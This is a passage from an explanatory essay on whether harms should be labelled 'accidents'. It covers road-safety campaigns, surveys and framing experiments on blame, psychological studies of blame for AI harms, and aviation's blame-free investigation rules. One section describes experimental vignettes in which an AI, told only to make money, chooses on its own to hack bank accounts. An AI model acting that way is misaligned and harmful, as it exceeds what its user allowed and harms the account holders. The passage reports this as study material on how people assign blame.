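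Two weeks later the journal reported, in *Politically correct—or just plain kooky?* (2001), that many responses had berated it for political correctness. In an exchange of letters between Shepherd and Sibbald, the Canadian Medical Association Journal promised to follow the journal's example. Pless recalled heavy criticism in a BMJ blog post, *NYPD joins in banning the A word* (2013), and wrote that many editors had neglected the ban.

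The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stylebook guides many American newsrooms, adopted a narrower rule in April 2016, which AZ Bike Law's *Was that an accident, or a crash?* reproduces. Under the rule, "accident" is generally acceptable for collisions and wrecks. When negligence is "claimed or proven", reporters should instead use "crash", "collision" or another term, because some people may read "accident" as "a term exonerating the person responsible".

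A claim of negligence is therefore enough reason to avoid "accident", even before a verdict. If nobody has claimed negligence, the word remains acceptable. Streetsblog complained in *Associated Press Cautions Journalists That Crashes Aren't Always "Accidents"* that this makes "accident" the default in breaking news, before anyone has investigated. Even supporters of the change sometimes misreport the rule. Vermont DMV's *Crash not accident* describes it as a recommendation to use other words "at least until culpability is proven", but under the rule, either a claim or proof of negligence is a reason to avoid "accident".

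The AP's cautious wording ("can be read by some") did not satisfy everyone. Merriam-Webster replied that it had no objection to "accident" in cases of negligence, and the magazine Reason argued that the word means only that a crash was unintentional. Jeff Larason, the Massachusetts highway safety director who led the lobbying of the AP, had posted, according to Richtel, a Merriam-Webster definition of an accident as an unexpected happening "not due to any fault or misconduct on the part of the person injured". This supports his case less than it seems to, because it excludes only fault by the injured person. If a speeding driver knocks down a pedestrian, the pedestrian has had an accident in this sense, even if the driver is entirely to blame.

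### The reasoning, link by link

The highway agency's 1997 proclamation, which AZ Bike Law also reproduces, contains much of the campaign's argument. Later campaigners supplied the rest, and put together it runs as follows:

1. "Accident" conveys that an event was outside human control. Mark Rosekind, who headed the agency in 2016, said that using the word was like saying "God made it happen".
2. People who think of crashes in this way come to accept them as inevitable. Norton described them as seeing the deaths as side effects of modern living.
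3. If a death was inevitable, nobody is responsible for it, so careless drivers escape blame and punishment.
4. There is also little point in paying to prevent the inevitable. In Streetsblog's *Help TA and Families for Safe Streets Convince the AP to Drop "Accident"* (2015), campaigners say that the word "erodes public and political will" for changes such as redesigned streets.
5. Changing the word will reverse the process, because the words people use affect how they think and behave.

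Links 3 and 4 need not change together. Carmakers in the 1920s favoured tough penalties for reckless drivers, partly because such drivers hurt the reputation of cars. If the public blames drivers more, it might demand safer streets and vehicles less, since the obvious remedy for a bad driver is punishment. A surgeon's 1998 letter, quoted by AZ Bike Law, attributes 85% of crashes to driver error, 10% to roads and surroundings, and 5% to vehicle failure. These figures support the claim that people can prevent crashes, but they direct attention to the driver, even though a better road might have made the same error harmless.

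Amy Cohen, whose son died in Brooklyn in 2013 when a driver ran him over, wants both kinds of remedy. In The Christian Science Monitor's *A new crash program on safety*, she says the AP's rule sends the message that cities can both fix dangerous streets and deter careless driving. She made a different argument to Richtel, that reporters should start with a neutral word because after a fatal crash the driver can give an account and the victim cannot. Davis and Pless quoted a similar point from an earlier editorial, that "crash" describes what a witness could see while "accident" adds an explanation without evidence. This argument assumes only that some readers take "accident" as a verdict and that the reporter does not yet know the cause, so it doesn't depend on any of the five links.

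The five links need evidence, and campaigners have offered little. When they told the blogger Kevin Drum on Twitter that the word "accident" leads people to accept road deaths, he called their claims "just assertions, not arguments" in Mother Jones' *"Accident" vs. "Crash"*.

### How far the vocabulary has changed

By 2016 at least 28 state transport departments had moved away from "accident", according to Larason's count, which Richtel reports. Nevada had replaced it with "crash" in dozens of places in its laws, and New York City and San Francisco had adopted similar policies. The Arkansas State Police had preferred "crash" since 1997, its spokesman told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette for *Safety advocates retire accident* (2016), giving the federal agency's reasoning almost word for word. Virginia's transport officials declined to change, telling Larason that drivers were comfortable with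 "accident" and might not think of a minor bump as a crash.

California's transport department, Caltrans, still makes the original case in a 2025 flyer. The flyer describes an accident as "void of fault" and says that using "crash" encourages people to look at causes and hold those responsible to account. Another reason it gives is that leading agencies and news outlets already say "crash".

The National Police Chiefs' Council has endorsed Britain's 2021 Road Collision Reporting Guidelines. In December 2024, RoadPeace, a charity for crash victims, published a study of their use. The journalist Laura Laker, who had helped develop the guidelines, examined 227 press releases from 45 police forces and found "accident" only eight times. But her freedom of information requests showed that five forces had formally adopted the guidelines and only one was actively applying them. The guidelines are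 probably not the main reason the word is rare, unless many forces follow them informally. Police press officers may have dropped it earlier, influenced by other campaigns or by each other.

Forces had almost stopped saying "accident", but Laker also found that 70% of the releases described vehicles as taking part in the collision, rather than the drivers whom the campaign wanted readers to notice. One described a vehicle that "attempted to drive the wrong way".

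The fact that agencies and editors dropped "accident" shows that campaigners persuaded them, but not that the change had any effect. They may have agreed because the argument sounded plausible or because the change was easy to make. American road deaths rose by about 8% in 2015, 18 years after the highway agency dropped the word, but many other things affect the number of deaths, so the rise does not show that the change failed. In 2013 the New York Police Department replaced "accident" with "collision", and at the same time it had its specialist investigators begin covering critical injuries as well as deaths and likely deaths. If the police then held more drivers to account, the larger number of investigations would be a more obvious explanation than the new word.

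### What people hear in the word

The first link is the easiest to test, because researchers can ask people what "accident" conveys to them. Deborah Girasek, a public health researcher, did this in a telephone survey of 943 American adults between August and October 1996, reported in *How members of the public interpret the word accident* (1999). The highway agency's campaign began the following year, so it cannot have influenced the answers. Interviewers told people to think of falls, drownings, fires, burns and accidental poisonings as well as car accidents, then asked four questions, all beginning "When you hear the word 'accident', do you usually think that what happened…"

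| End of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| could have been prevented, or not? | 83% said it could |
| could have been predicted, or not? | 71% said it could not, and about 25% said it could |
| was controlled by fate, or not? | 26% said it was |
| was done on purpose, or not? | 94% said it was not, and 4% said it was |

At most 17% of respondents took "accident" to mean something that nobody could have prevented, and this figure includes anyone who did not know. The claim that the word makes harm sound inevitable is therefore false for most of them. The word most strongly conveyed a lack of intention, the meaning Byrnes and Bensinger defended. However, a substantial minority (26%) took it to imply fate, and these people were more often under 40 and without a college education.

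The answers about prediction give the campaigners more support. Davis and Pless based their ban on the claim that people understand accidents to be unpredictable, and 71% of Girasek's respondents did. But Davis and Pless added "and therefore unavoidable", and most respondents did not draw that conclusion. Since 83% thought accidents were preventable and 71% thought they were unpredictable, at least 54% must have thought they were both.

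Girasek's explanation is that experts think about populations, while the public thinks about individual events. An epidemiologist can predict roughly how many people will drown next year and which groups face the most risk, but nobody can predict who will drown or when. A parent can consider a child's fall unpredictable in that second sense and still put a gate on the stairs. Girasek's question did not separate the two senses, so the 71% figure does not measure how many people think accidents are legally unforeseeable. Legal foreseeability concerns only the general kind of harm.

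The survey has weaknesses. Only 35% of the households known to be eligible took part, although those that refused were in neighbourhoods very similar in age, income, education and race to those of the participants. Interviewers also asked people to think about the word "accident" and report their own associations with it. Someone who reads past the word in a headline may react differently.

Other surveys found similar results. Girasek cites one in which 87% of 404 American parents agreed that most accidents are preventable, and a British one in which 89% of 80 urban mothers said that children's accidents could mostly be prevented. The lowest figure she reports comes from a poor neighbourhood in Glasgow, where 61% of parents disagreed with the opposite statement, that accidents just happen and nothing can stop them. People in surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, which may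 have inflated some of the higher figures. The Glasgow parents may also have had more reason to feel powerless.

The same 943 Americans were less optimistic when they estimated numbers. Girasek (2001), in *Public beliefs about the preventability of unintentional injury deaths*, found that on average they thought 56% of "fatal accidents" were preventable. For particular causes, the average estimate of the share of deaths that were preventable ranged from 53% for falls to 70% for accidental poisoning, with motor vehicle crashes at 62%. So people who usually think of an accident as preventable may also believe that a large minority of fatal ones are not.

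Girasek (2023), in *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word "Accident"?*, reviewed eleven studies from seven countries, published between 1979 and 2012. In every study, a majority of respondents (56 to 89%) thought accidents were preventable, even though the questions used the word "accident". Two of the studies also replaced "accident" with "injury", which did not affect the answers. Girasek concluded that the objection to the word rests "more upon conviction than evidence".

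That is a fair description of the first link. The history of the BMJ ban also supports it, because Davis and Pless cited Girasek's survey and answered her worry that the campaign might lead people to blame victims, but did not answer her finding that most people already thought accidents preventable. Still, the studies in her review are about preventability, and people can think a harm was preventable without thinking that anyone deserves blame for it. They might also blame the wrong person. Girasek's 1999 paper notes that people often regard the parents of drowned children as incompetent and uncaring. It also cites research in which people were less willing to pay for public programmes against deaths that the victims could have avoided, and saw less need for strict regulation of hazards that seemed controllable. If this research is right, teaching people that crashes are preventable could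 reduce demand for safer roads, contrary to link 4.

The campaigners' best answer is that police officers, prosecutors and transport officials matter more as an audience than the general public, because they decide whether to investigate a death and what to change afterwards. Girasek says her survey cannot show how policy makers and professionals understand "accident". Pless's blog post gives the example of a truck driver in New York who hit and killed a cyclist and left the scene. The police brought no charge, and the cyclist's family protested that the investigation had been lax. A police spokesman told a newspaper, "There's no criminality. That's why they call it an accident."

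The spokesman gave the lack of a crime as the reason for using the word, so the remark is not evidence that the word made officers investigate less. But ordinary carelessness is often not a crime, so when police use "accident" to mean "no crime", the public may hear "no fault". When the department changed its vocabulary, it explained that the term had sometimes given a false impression that there was no fault or liability. Bijur (1995), in *What's in a name?*, had already proposed that researchers give up the word, while people who speak to the public keep using it and insist that accidents are preventable and predictable.

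### What carries over to AI

Cohen's argument for a neutral word carries over best to AI. Someone who reports that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose usually doesn't know at first whether the developer was careless, so they should avoid a word that a minority of readers will take as a verdict. The AP's rule covers collisions and wrecks, so it applies to a self-driving car but not to a chatbot. Davis and Pless's advice to name the event is more useful, because "a chatbot gave the wrong dose" is clearer than "an AI accident" or "an AI incident".

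The survey results are less certain to apply to AI. Girasek's respondents knew how people prevent fires and falls. Few people know how developers test AI systems, so the public might take "AI accident" to mean something nobody could have prevented, because they cannot think of a precaution. The word could then do more harm when applied to AI than to road crashes. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat the 83% as an estimate for AI.

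The campaign's claim that crashes are predictable also depends on how common they are. About 38,000 people died on American roads in 2015, and researchers can count such deaths and trace their causes. The same reasoning works for mistakes that chatbots make every day, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. Anyone who calls such a catastrophe predictable has to argue from the design of the systems and the conduct of their developers.

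Laker's press releases suggest a problem that replacing the word "accident" would not solve. "The vehicle attempted to drive the wrong way" leaves out the driver, and "the chatbot recommended an overdose" leaves out the company that trained it. An editor can easily correct the first sentence because somebody was driving. The second is already accurate, and to add the developer's role, the editor would have to find out which of its decisions led to the recommendation.

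The greatest difference is who might be at fault. A driver is an individual with a familiar duty of care. The highway code sets out much of that duty and the driving test checks it, so a reader who sees the word "crash" knows to ask whether the driver was speeding, drunk or looking at a phone. A developer is an organisation in which different people choose the training data, run the tests and approve the release, and people still dispute what it owes to those its systems may harm. Dropping "accident" would remove a possible excuse without telling anyone what a careful developer would have done. A developer also resembles a carmaker more than a driver, and carmakers were content to see reckless drivers punished. If a similar campaign about AI succeeded, the extra blame might fall on whoever was operating the system when it failed.

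## Experiments on how wording shifts blame

Girasek's survey recorded what people say "accident" means to them, but people often misjudge what influences them. A reader who knows that most accidents are preventable might still blame a company less after seeing the word in a news report.

Comparing real news reports would not answer the question either. Police and reporters may choose "accident" because nobody seems to be at fault, as the New York police spokesman did. Readers would then blame people less because of the facts, not the word. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning readers to different versions of a report, so any difference in blame beyond chance must come from the text. But if the versions differ in several ways, nobody can tell which change mattered. This is the main weakness of the best-known experiment on crash reporting.

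### One crash, three reports

In 2019 Tara Goddard of Texas A&M University and three colleagues gave 999 people a short news story about an invented crash in which a driver kills a pedestrian. Each person read one of three versions. *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions*, a summary adapted from their paper, reproduces all three.

The first version imitated the way local newspapers usually report crashes. Its headline was "Pedestrian struck and killed on east side", and the story called the event a "fatal accident". It mentioned that the dead man wore dark clothing. The driver appeared only in the last sentence, which said he was not impaired and had stayed at the scene.

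In the second version the headline became "Driver hits, kills pedestrian on east side", and "accident" became "crash". The story now said that the driver struck the man with his car, and it left out the dark clothing.

The third version kept these changes and added that this was the city's eighth pedestrian death that year, 20% more than at the same point a year earlier. It also added that three pedestrians had died on the same stretch of road, a busy shopping street with fast traffic and a lack of streetlights. Media researchers call this thematic framing, reporting an event as part of a pattern with common causes. The first two versions used episodic framing, which presents an event as a one-off.

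Readers of the second version put 30% less blame on the pedestrian than readers of the first, and more on the driver. They were also more willing to punish the driver, according to an extract from the paper published as Streetsblog USA's *Hey, Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019). Support for changes to infrastructure was almost the same, at 85.3% of one group and 85.2% of the other, according to Jalopnik's *Words Apparently Matter When It Comes To Car Crashes*. It rose only among people who read the version with context, to 93.4%. Those readers also gave more support to enforcement and lower speeds, and less to an educational campaign.

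These results fit the road-safety campaigners' claim about blame better than their claim about public demand for safer streets. When Goddard and her colleagues reworded the story without adding context, the change shifted blame but not demand for better roads. Support was already high, so it had limited room to rise, but the third version showed that it could.

Even the result on blame shows little about the effect of the word "accident" itself. The researchers changed "accident" to "crash" in a single sentence, but they also changed the subject of the headline, named the driver as the person who struck the man, and removed the mention of his dark clothing. Removing the clothing is the most serious problem because it changes the evidence as well as the wording. Drivers find it harder to see someone in dark clothes on a badly lit road in the evening, so a reader who learns about the clothes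 has a reason to blame the pedestrian.

The word "accident" may obscure how preventable a crash was, but the experiment did not test this. Popular accounts of the research sometimes leave that out. *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* lists a separate effect for each newspaper habit, including this one for "accident". Hannigan (2021) repeats the claim in *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes*, a news article for Rutgers University, where two of the researchers worked.

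### The German replication

A German version of the experiment comes closer to testing wording alone. In *Language Matters* (2025), von Schneidemesser and Caviola gave 1,537 people one of three reports of an invented crash. They chose participants to match the German population in age, gender, income and region. The first report used typical German newspaper phrasing, the second focused on the driver, and the third also gave context.

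| Outcome | Usual phrasing | Driver-focused | Driver-focused with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility assigned to the pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Responsibility assigned to the driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Responsibility assigned to other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Readers who thought no penalty appropriate | 22.2% | 18.1% | 11.5% |
| Readers who approved of a fine | 45.0% | 44.5% | 44.6% |
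| Readers who approved of revoking the driver's licence | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Readers who approved of jail | 13.1% | 14.4% | 21.4% |
| Support for a "safe walking" campaign | 52.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% |
| Support for more police checks on drivers | 65.4% | 67.7% | 70.9% |
| Support for redesigning the street | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

The reports differed only partly in their use of the word "accident". The first had *Unfall*, the usual German word for an accident, in its heading and opening sentence, while the other two had *Kollision* in the heading. But all three said that paramedics had treated the man at the *Unfallstelle*, the accident site, and the third also used a similar compound. Every participant then had to say how responsible each party was for "the accident". All participants therefore saw the word, which would tend to weaken any effect of varying it.

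*Unfall* also has associations that "accident" lacks. It contains the stem of the verb "to fall", which von Schneidemesser and Caviola argue makes the event seem to happen without anyone doing it. Even a clean result about *Unfall* might therefore not apply to "accident".

Several other phrases changed along with the noun. The first report said that the man fell and, translated literally from German, got himself severe injuries. In the second, the force of the impact threw him to the ground, which might suggest that the car was going fast. Otherwise, the two reports gave nearly the same facts. Both said that the pedestrian was on the road for unknown reasons and that the driver had overlooked him, and neither mentioned his clothes.

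Responsibility assigned to the pedestrian fell by 4.5 percentage points between these two reports, or about 9% of its original level, compared with 30% in the United States. The countries and questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the American effect came from removing the mention of dark clothing. The German figure is probably the better guide to the effect of rephrasing alone. If the wording changes all shifted blame in the same direction, changing the noun accounts for only part of that effect.

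Effects on punishment were less consistent. Fewer readers of the driver-focused report wanted no penalty and more would have revoked the driver's licence, but the statistical evidence for both differences was weak. After von Schneidemesser and Caviola capped extreme answers, the average jail term among readers who chose jail rose from 262 days with the usual phrasing to 426 with the driver-focused report. The average licence ban among those who chose one fell from 2.7 years to 2.0, possibly because the additional readers who chose a ban did not feel strongly about it.

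### When only the label changes

The two studies in Girasek's review that replaced "accident" with "injury" came close to isolating the word's effect. They found no difference in perceived preventability, which is the most direct evidence on the word and goes against the campaigners' position. But the studies did not measure blame, and "injury" is an imperfect substitute because it names the harm to a person, whereas "accident" names the event that caused it.

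Durham, Rosen and Gronlund (2024), in *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments*, measured blame for an event unrelated to AI. In 1921 white residents of Tulsa, Oklahoma, attacked the city's Black district. Americans long called this the Tulsa Race Riot, and a state commission renamed it the Tulsa Race Massacre in 2018. The researchers gave 306 people, some of them Oklahoma students and the rest British residents, the same 827-word factual summary, changing only the label, which appeared nine times as "riot", "massacre" or "event". Participants then rated Black Tulsans, white Tulsans and the police on causal responsibility, blame, punishment and related matters.

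The researchers expected "massacre" to raise blame on white Tulsans and "riot" to raise it on Black Tulsans. "Riot" did lead to the harshest ratings of Black Tulsans among people who already knew about the attack, but among people who did not, "massacre" led to the harshest ratings, contrary to the prediction. The label made no significant difference to ratings of white Tulsans in either group.

Prior knowledge had a more consistent effect. People who already knew about the attack rated white Tulsans and the police more harshly, and Black Tulsans more leniently. But most of them were Oklahoma students, so they may have differed from the other participants in other ways too. The British sample also shrank from 347 people to 122 after the researchers excluded incomplete and unusually fast or slow responses, among others.

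"Riot" and "massacre" are far more loaded than "accident" and "crash". If repeating them nine times did not change how people judged the attackers, a single use of "accident" probably has little effect on readers who have a full account of what happened. But most people who hear about an AI harm do not have an 827-word account of the facts. They may see only a headline, so the label is a larger part of what they know.

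There is better evidence that grammar affects blame. Durham and colleagues describe earlier experiments that compared agentive sentences, which identify who did something, with non-agentive ones, which describe only what happened. People who read agentive descriptions of accidents assigned more blame and harsher punishment, even when they already knew about the event and had visual information about it. In other research, people were more likely to think a person or organisation had caused an event when a report described their actions in the active voice. This suggests that changing "a chatbot gave a fatal dose" to "a company released a chatbot that gave a fatal dose" may affect blame more than removing the word "accident".

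### What context does to blame

Adding context had opposite effects on driver blame in the two crash experiments. In the United States, it slightly lowered blame on the driver and raised blame on "other" factors. In Germany, it raised the share of responsibility assigned to other factors from 7.5% to 12.0%, but also raised the driver's share from 48.1% to 54.8%. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola write that their findings largely confirm the American ones, which is fair for blame on the pedestrian but not for the effect of context on driver blame.

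The two contexts contained different facts. The American story described a dangerous road with fast traffic and poor lighting. The German report said that the road had no pedestrian crossing and that police measurements showed drivers often exceeded the speed limit there, so some readers presumably suspected this driver of speeding too. The German researchers also removed the statement that the driver had overlooked the pedestrian, which had served as an excuse. Their third version therefore shows the combined effect of adding context and removing an excuse.

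Context also changed what German readers meant by "other" factors. Readers who assigned these factors some responsibility had to explain their answer. About 65% of explanations from readers of the usual phrasing concerned the weather or surroundings, such as rain or darkness. With context, this fell to 26%, and more people mentioned infrastructure and rules. So context made readers think less about conditions nobody controls and more about things a city could change, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe would hope.

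The effect on the policies people supported was smaller. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola say that context increased support for structural interventions, but the increase in support for redesigning the street was not statistically significant. The increase for police checks, which target individual drivers, was significant. The group that read the context also had somewhat fewer supporters of the far-right AfD than the other two groups, which might explain part of these small differences.

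Shah worried that calling an AI harm structural would suggest that no particular company was at fault. The American result gives this worry some support, since readers who learned about the pattern blamed the individual slightly less. The German result shows that blame does not always fall, because a description of a pattern can include how people behave. For AI, a report might say that developers are under pressure to release products quickly, or that they often release products before finishing their safety tests. Both statements describe a pattern, but the second also criticizes developers, and readers may apply that criticism to the company in the story.

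It also matters whether the report focuses on the developer. The crash reports gave readers one living person to blame, and anyone responsible for the road fell under "other". Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose because a chatbot recommended it. If the report focuses on the nurse, the developer is in the background, as the road authority was. Adding that the same chatbot has made eight such errors would then probably shift blame towards the developer. If the report already focuses on the developer, context about competition might shift blame from it to rivals or regulators. The same structural explanation could therefore increase blame on a developer in one report and reduce it in another. This is a prediction from research on road crashes, and nobody seems to have tested it for AI.

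Small shifts are also hard to interpret because the German readers' percentages had to add up to 100. Anyone who gave more to other factors had to give less to the driver or the pedestrian, but may still have thought the driver behaved just as badly. Experiments on AI have since shown how much the format of the question can matter.

### Blame when an AI causes harm

Hannigan objects to sentences in which a car hits a person, writing that they have no place in crash reporting "until self-driving cars are available". An AI system often is what acted, so naming it is accurate. The important question for developer responsibility is whether people who blame the machine blame its maker less.

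People blame machines, and they do so more when the machines seem human or independent. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment in which a human-like robot drew more blame for a failed task than a machine-like one. In another experiment, a robot that behaved autonomously got more blame or credit than one that did not, even when its autonomous behaviour had not contributed to the task.

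In an experiment from *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested whether giving an AI a personality changed how much people blamed it and the company behind it. The 163 participants read about an AI that had put high-status staff first in line for COVID-19 vaccines, or one that had censored important news. For half of them, Joo gave the AI a personality. The vaccine system, for example, became "Tay", a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants blamed the AI more when it had a personality (3.03 against 2.36). They also blamed the company slightly more (6.04 against 5.63), but that difference was not statistically significant.

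Another experiment produced a different result. Joo told 101 people about a video service whose AI had let a three-year-old watch violent cartoons. This time participants divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company, the company's AI management team and the government. When Joo described the AI as "Tony", a fun-loving guitar player who could make intentional decisions, its share rose from 5.8% to 10.2% and the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. Joo calls this scapegoating, but warns that the finding depends on how one measures blame.

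The evidence for it is weak. Joo used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and neither change would have been significant in the usual two-sided test. The programmer's share also rose slightly. Together, the company, its AI team and the programmer went from 83% of the responsibility to 79%, a drop about equal to the AI's gain. In this format, any gain for the AI had to reduce someone else's share. On the separate scales, where participants could blame one party more without blaming another less, they blamed the humanised AI more but did not blame the company less.

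Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, also used separate scales, from 0 to 100, to measure the blame given to the user and the AI in stories where an AI hacks bank accounts. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user told the AI only to make money and the AI chose to hack, the user's rating fell to 49.7 and the AI's rose to 73.7. The ratings barely changed further when the AI also chose its own goal.

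A later experiment by Carro and Lagnado added the developer. In one story, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. The first developer was reckless, and the second looks negligent because it missed a danger that the tests could have revealed. Participants saw both developers as important causes of the harm, and their blame ratings did not differ significantly between the stories.

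Ordinary readers may therefore care less than criminal lawyers about whether a developer knew of the danger. But the story with the reckless developer also had a user who ordered the hacking, while the story with the negligent developer had a user who wanted only money. The malicious user might have drawn some blame away from the reckless developer and hidden a difference between the two developers.

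The second story describes an accident in the sense that no one intended the harm, yet participants still held the developer responsible. This supports the defenders of "accident" on one point, since people can blame a developer without suspecting malice. However, participants knew from the story that the developer had skipped its tests, while news reports often appear before anyone knows this kind of detail.

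Adding the developer to the story lowered ratings of the user but hardly changed ratings of the AI. Participants rated each party separately, so adding one party did not automatically lower the ratings of the others. People seem to divide blame among the humans involved and judge the AI on its own. If so, a developer benefits more when the user looks at fault than when the AI does. However, Carro and Lagnado compared participants from separate experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

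Courts cannot hold an AI system itself liable, because it is not a legal person and cannot pay anybody. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with the AI's share of the fault when they learn this. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two invented cases each. The cases included a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice and an AI that deleted a business's data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the AI itself and the deployer, meaning the company that offered the system to users. The deployer may not be the developer, and Nguyen and colleagues leave any split between the two to the contracts between them.

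About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting data without asking anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately because the company had not been directly involved. The researchers then told all participants that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

In 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share went to the user or the victim. One participant had given 10% to the victim, 35% to the user, 40% to the deployer and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the same person gave 25% to the victim, 45% to the user and 30% to the deployer, whose share fell even though the AI's 15% had to be divided among the other three.

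The 73% is probably too high as a measure of how often deployers escape blame, because it includes people who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for that, the figure was 27%. Some of those participants may have changed their minds for other reasons, and there was no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing about the law to rule this out. The risk is still worth taking seriously at the lower figure, because a person could lose compensation if a juror first blames the machine.

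Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and thinking that AI systems have minds. Joo asked participants about the AI in the story, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about the systems participants used in daily life, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. One earlier study that Nguyen and colleagues review found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected developers to pay more.

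### The experiment nobody has run

None of these AI experiments varied whether the harm was called an "accident", and it appears that no other published experiment has done so for an AI harm. Joo changed the machine's personality, Carro and Lagnado changed what the parties did, and Nguyen and colleagues changed who could bear fault. Testing the word would be fairly cheap, and the earlier studies show which mistakes to avoid.

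The story could be about a hospital chatbot that recommends a fatal dose. One group would read about an "accident", another about an "incident", and a third about an "overdose", since Davis and Pless advise naming the event. Every other word would stay the same. The questions would ask about "what happened" to avoid exposing the other groups to the word "accident", as happened with the German participants. A fourth group could read a more dramatic label, such as "rogue AI", which some 2026 headlines used.

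Each version should state that nobody wanted to harm the patient. Byrnes argued that "accident" lowers blame only in comparison with deliberate harm. If readers who see "accident" still blame the developer less, then the word lowers blame for some reason other than ruling out malice. If blame does not differ between versions, Byrnes's account is probably right for this kind of story.

The researchers should also vary what readers learn about the developer. Some would learn nothing about it, as in most early news reports. Others would learn that it had tested the doses thoroughly, had never thought to check them, or had released the chatbot even though its managers had read about earlier overdoses. Krueger's complaint would be strongest if "accident" lowered blame even for the careless and reckless developers. If the word made a difference only when readers knew nothing about the developer,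 the result would fit Shah's point about Boeing, because publishing the facts would be enough to correct the word's effect. The same result would also support the Associated Press, which avoids the word once someone has alleged negligence, and Amy Cohen, who wants to avoid it even earlier.

Participants would rate the blame due to the developer, the hospital, the nurse and the AI on separate scales. A randomly chosen half would also divide 100% of the blame among the four. Comparing the two measures would show whether the developer's share fell because participants blamed it less or only because they blamed others more. All participants would also say how foreseeable the harm was, whether the authorities should investigate, and what the developer should pay or change. At the end, the researchers could ask what the label had meant to them, since any effect on blame might come mostly from the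 minority who associate "accident" with fate.

In a second stage, everyone could read an official finding that the developer had been negligent, then rate the parties again. The new ratings would show whether readers who first saw "accident" in the headline still blamed the developer less.

The experiment would have to be large. In Germany, rewriting the whole report moved the driver's share by 4.6 points, while individual answers typically differed from the average by about 23 points. Researchers would need about 410 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size by the usual statistical standard. If the noun alone had half that effect, they would need about 1,650 readers for each version, or roughly 3,300 in total to compare "accident" with "incident" when readers know nothing about the developer. A finding of no difference among a few hundred participants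 would not settle the dispute.

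## What official records call AI harms

Any effect of the word "accident" on investigations and remedies would most likely appear in official records. Aviation is a good first case because its investigators have used the word officially for decades and are known for examining causes closely. The people who keep records of AI harms mostly chose "incident" instead.

### Accidents without blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention contains the international rules for investigating air crashes. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted the first version in 1951. The 2010 edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation*, defines an event during a flight as an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, if the aircraft needs major repair, or if it goes missing. The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone could have foreseen the event or was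 careless.

Intention makes little difference either. The definition excludes injuries that people inflict on themselves or one another, such as a stabbing in the cabin, but it has no such exception for a wrecked or missing aircraft. In March 2026 ICAO referred to recent accidents "linked to suspected acts of unlawful interference", the industry's term for crimes such as hijacking and sabotage. An aviation accident can therefore be deliberate, which is a broader meaning than either side uses in the dispute about AI.

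In aviation, "incident" is a milder word than "accident". It covers events other than accidents that affect safety or could do so, and a serious incident differs from an accident "only in the result". A near collision between two airliners, for example, is a serious incident rather than an accident. An aviation investigator might therefore find "incident" a strangely weak word for a death caused by a chatbot.

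The only objective of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent further accidents and incidents. ICAO adds that "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability", and that identifying a cause does not imply fault. The current edition, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), keeps that objective. Courts and regulators can still pursue fault, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires separate proceedings for that.

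Investigators want this separation because they depend on what people tell them. A mechanic who fitted the wrong part may be the only person who knows why, but has good reason to say little if they expect a prosecutor to read the interview. In 2001 ICAO added provisions on voluntary reporting and a non-punitive environment. In 2006 it added protection against the inappropriate use of safety information, mainly in legal proceedings against operational staff. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Applauds ICAO Amendment to Annex 13* (2006) welcomed the change. The reasoning is plausible, but the effect on disclosure is hard to measure because nobody can count what people would otherwise have withheld.

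Separating safety investigations from decisions about fault has drawbacks. Bereaved families who want to know who was at fault have to look beyond the investigators' report, and prosecutors may have to gather evidence again. If no court or regulator takes up the question of fault, it goes unanswered. The safety investigation can also fail. ICAO said in its March 2026 announcement that some authorities had ended investigations early or handed them entirely to other organisations, so that reports came late or never. From November 2028, amended rules will make clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence, and new guidance will include ways to handle conflicts of interest.

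A report that assigns no blame can still contain much of the evidence needed to assign it. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the airline association IATA and the pilots' association IFALPA, the final report on an aircraft accident covers the facts, the immediate causes and any deeper systemic ones, and the investigating state should publish it within a year if possible. Investigators also send ICAO a short data record that includes the aircraft's manufacturer and model, the phase of flight and the type of event, but the summary lists no entry for fault. A researcher could therefore use these records to count accidents by manufacturer, but not to determine how many were the manufacturer's fault.

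### What happened to Boeing

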